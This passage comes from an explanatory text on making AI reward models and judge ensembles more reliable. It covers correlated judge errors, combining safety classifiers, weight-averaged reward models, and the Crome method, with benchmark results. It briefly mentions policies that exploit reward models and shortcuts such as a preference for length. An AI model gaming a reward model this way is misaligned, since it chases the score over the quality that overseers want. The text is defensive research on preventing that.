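independent judges. In their experiments, four judges were worth only about 1.5. By the formula, the average correlation was about 0.56. At that correlation, ten judges would be worth 1.7 and an unlimited number only 1.8. The researchers measured errors against yet another judge, however, and random mistakes by that judge look like errors that all the others share. The true figure could therefore be higher than 1.5.

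Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone, including any disagreement among them, can't reveal an error that affects all the judges equally, because the judges would give the same scores to a response that deserved them. Detecting such an error requires outside evidence, such as human labels or answers that a program can check.

They also compared ways of combining five judges on 120 maths questions, with 32 responses to each question from a very small language model. Choosing by the judges' mean score selected a correct response 10% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. The other combining rules scored between 9.2% and 10.8%, and none was reliably better than the mean. Picking a correct response whenever there was one would have succeeded 37% of the time, so the ensembles missed most of the available improvement. The language model answered only about 3% of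 questions correctly on a single try, so this was an unusually hard test with few correct responses to find.

An ensemble can even do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Luck inflates the best of 15 scores a little, but probably not by enough to explain a six-point gap. These models answered questions directly instead of scoring responses, so the gap may be a different size for reward models.

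The simplest way to combine two safety classifiers is to flag a request if either one flags it. If each misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, the pair misses 1% and wrongly flags nearly 2%. If the second classifier instead misses half of the harmful requests that the first misses, the pair misses 5%. The developer should compare the pair with each classifier alone at the same false positive rate, since a single classifier with a looser cut-off might catch as many harmful requests.

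### Averaging the models themselves

An ensemble of five large reward models takes about five times as much computing to run as one. Ensembles whose members share most of their parameters need less computing. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one kind that puts several scoring heads on a single language model, and another that gives each member its own small set of added parameters. It reports that earlier work found the second kind more effective against policies that exploit the reward model.

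Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and co-authors proposed in 2024, reduce the computation further. The developer trains several reward models from the same starting point under different conditions, then averages their parameters into one model. If the reward models differed only in a linear head, the averaged model would give exactly the average of their scores. If they also differ deeper in the network, the match is only approximate, which is why they need a common starting point.

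*UMM-RM* credits this kind of averaging with making reward models more reliable on unfamiliar data. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on the same original language model share more mistakes than those built on different ones. Their results suggest that weight averaging mainly reduces errors that vary between training runs. It is unlikely to remove a preference for long answers that comes from the shared data.

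### Training a reward model to ignore shortcuts

If every candidate relies on the same shortcut, the developer has to change the training. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome that doesn't require a list of shortcuts:

1. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
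2. It rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question, so that neither answer is any use, and label each pair a tie.
4. They drop the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence, and train on the rest together with the original data.

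Suppose a rewrite makes an answer more accurate but also longer. From that pair alone, the reward model could learn to prefer either accuracy or length. Pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie discourages a preference for length, because one answer is still longer but neither helps. The loss for a tie is the average of the ordinary losses for preferring each answer. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.95 when they differ by 1.5, so training pushes the scores together.

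Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. These are the RewardBench accuracies for reward models built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
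| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

The researchers made six such comparisons, with three base models and two types of reward model. Crome beat RRM on safety and reasoning in all six, but did worse on ordinary chat in five and on hard chat in three. A developer of a general chatbot might therefore prefer RRM despite its lower average.

The team also rebuilt reWordBench, Wu and colleagues' set of altered items, from its published description. The version of Crome that compares two responses directly was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 changes. But its relative drop in accuracy from the original items to the altered ones was only slightly smaller, at 19.8% against RRM's 21.5%. Much of Crome's lead on altered items therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the original items.

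In a best-of-N test, GPT-4 compared the responses chosen by Crome with those chosen by an ordinary reward model. Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% at N = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at N = 32. The rest were ties. At both values of N, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, so the gap grew because there were fewer ties. The larger gap therefore doesn't really support Srivastava and colleagues' view that the gains at large N are evidence that Crome resists rare shortcuts.

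Crome also depends on the language model that lists the qualities and rewrites the answers. If that model overlooks a quality, the new pairs won't train the reward model to recognise it. When the open Gemma 3 replaced the original Gemini model, the version of Crome that compares responses directly fell from an average of 87.8% on RewardBench to 85.2%, which was still better than RRM. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) is one later paper on separating real causes of quality from shortcuts.

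Srivastava and colleagues also tried other ways of making tied pairs. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, while a different kind of tie gave the best average on reWordBench. A developer who uses either score to pick a version therefore needs another test for the final check.
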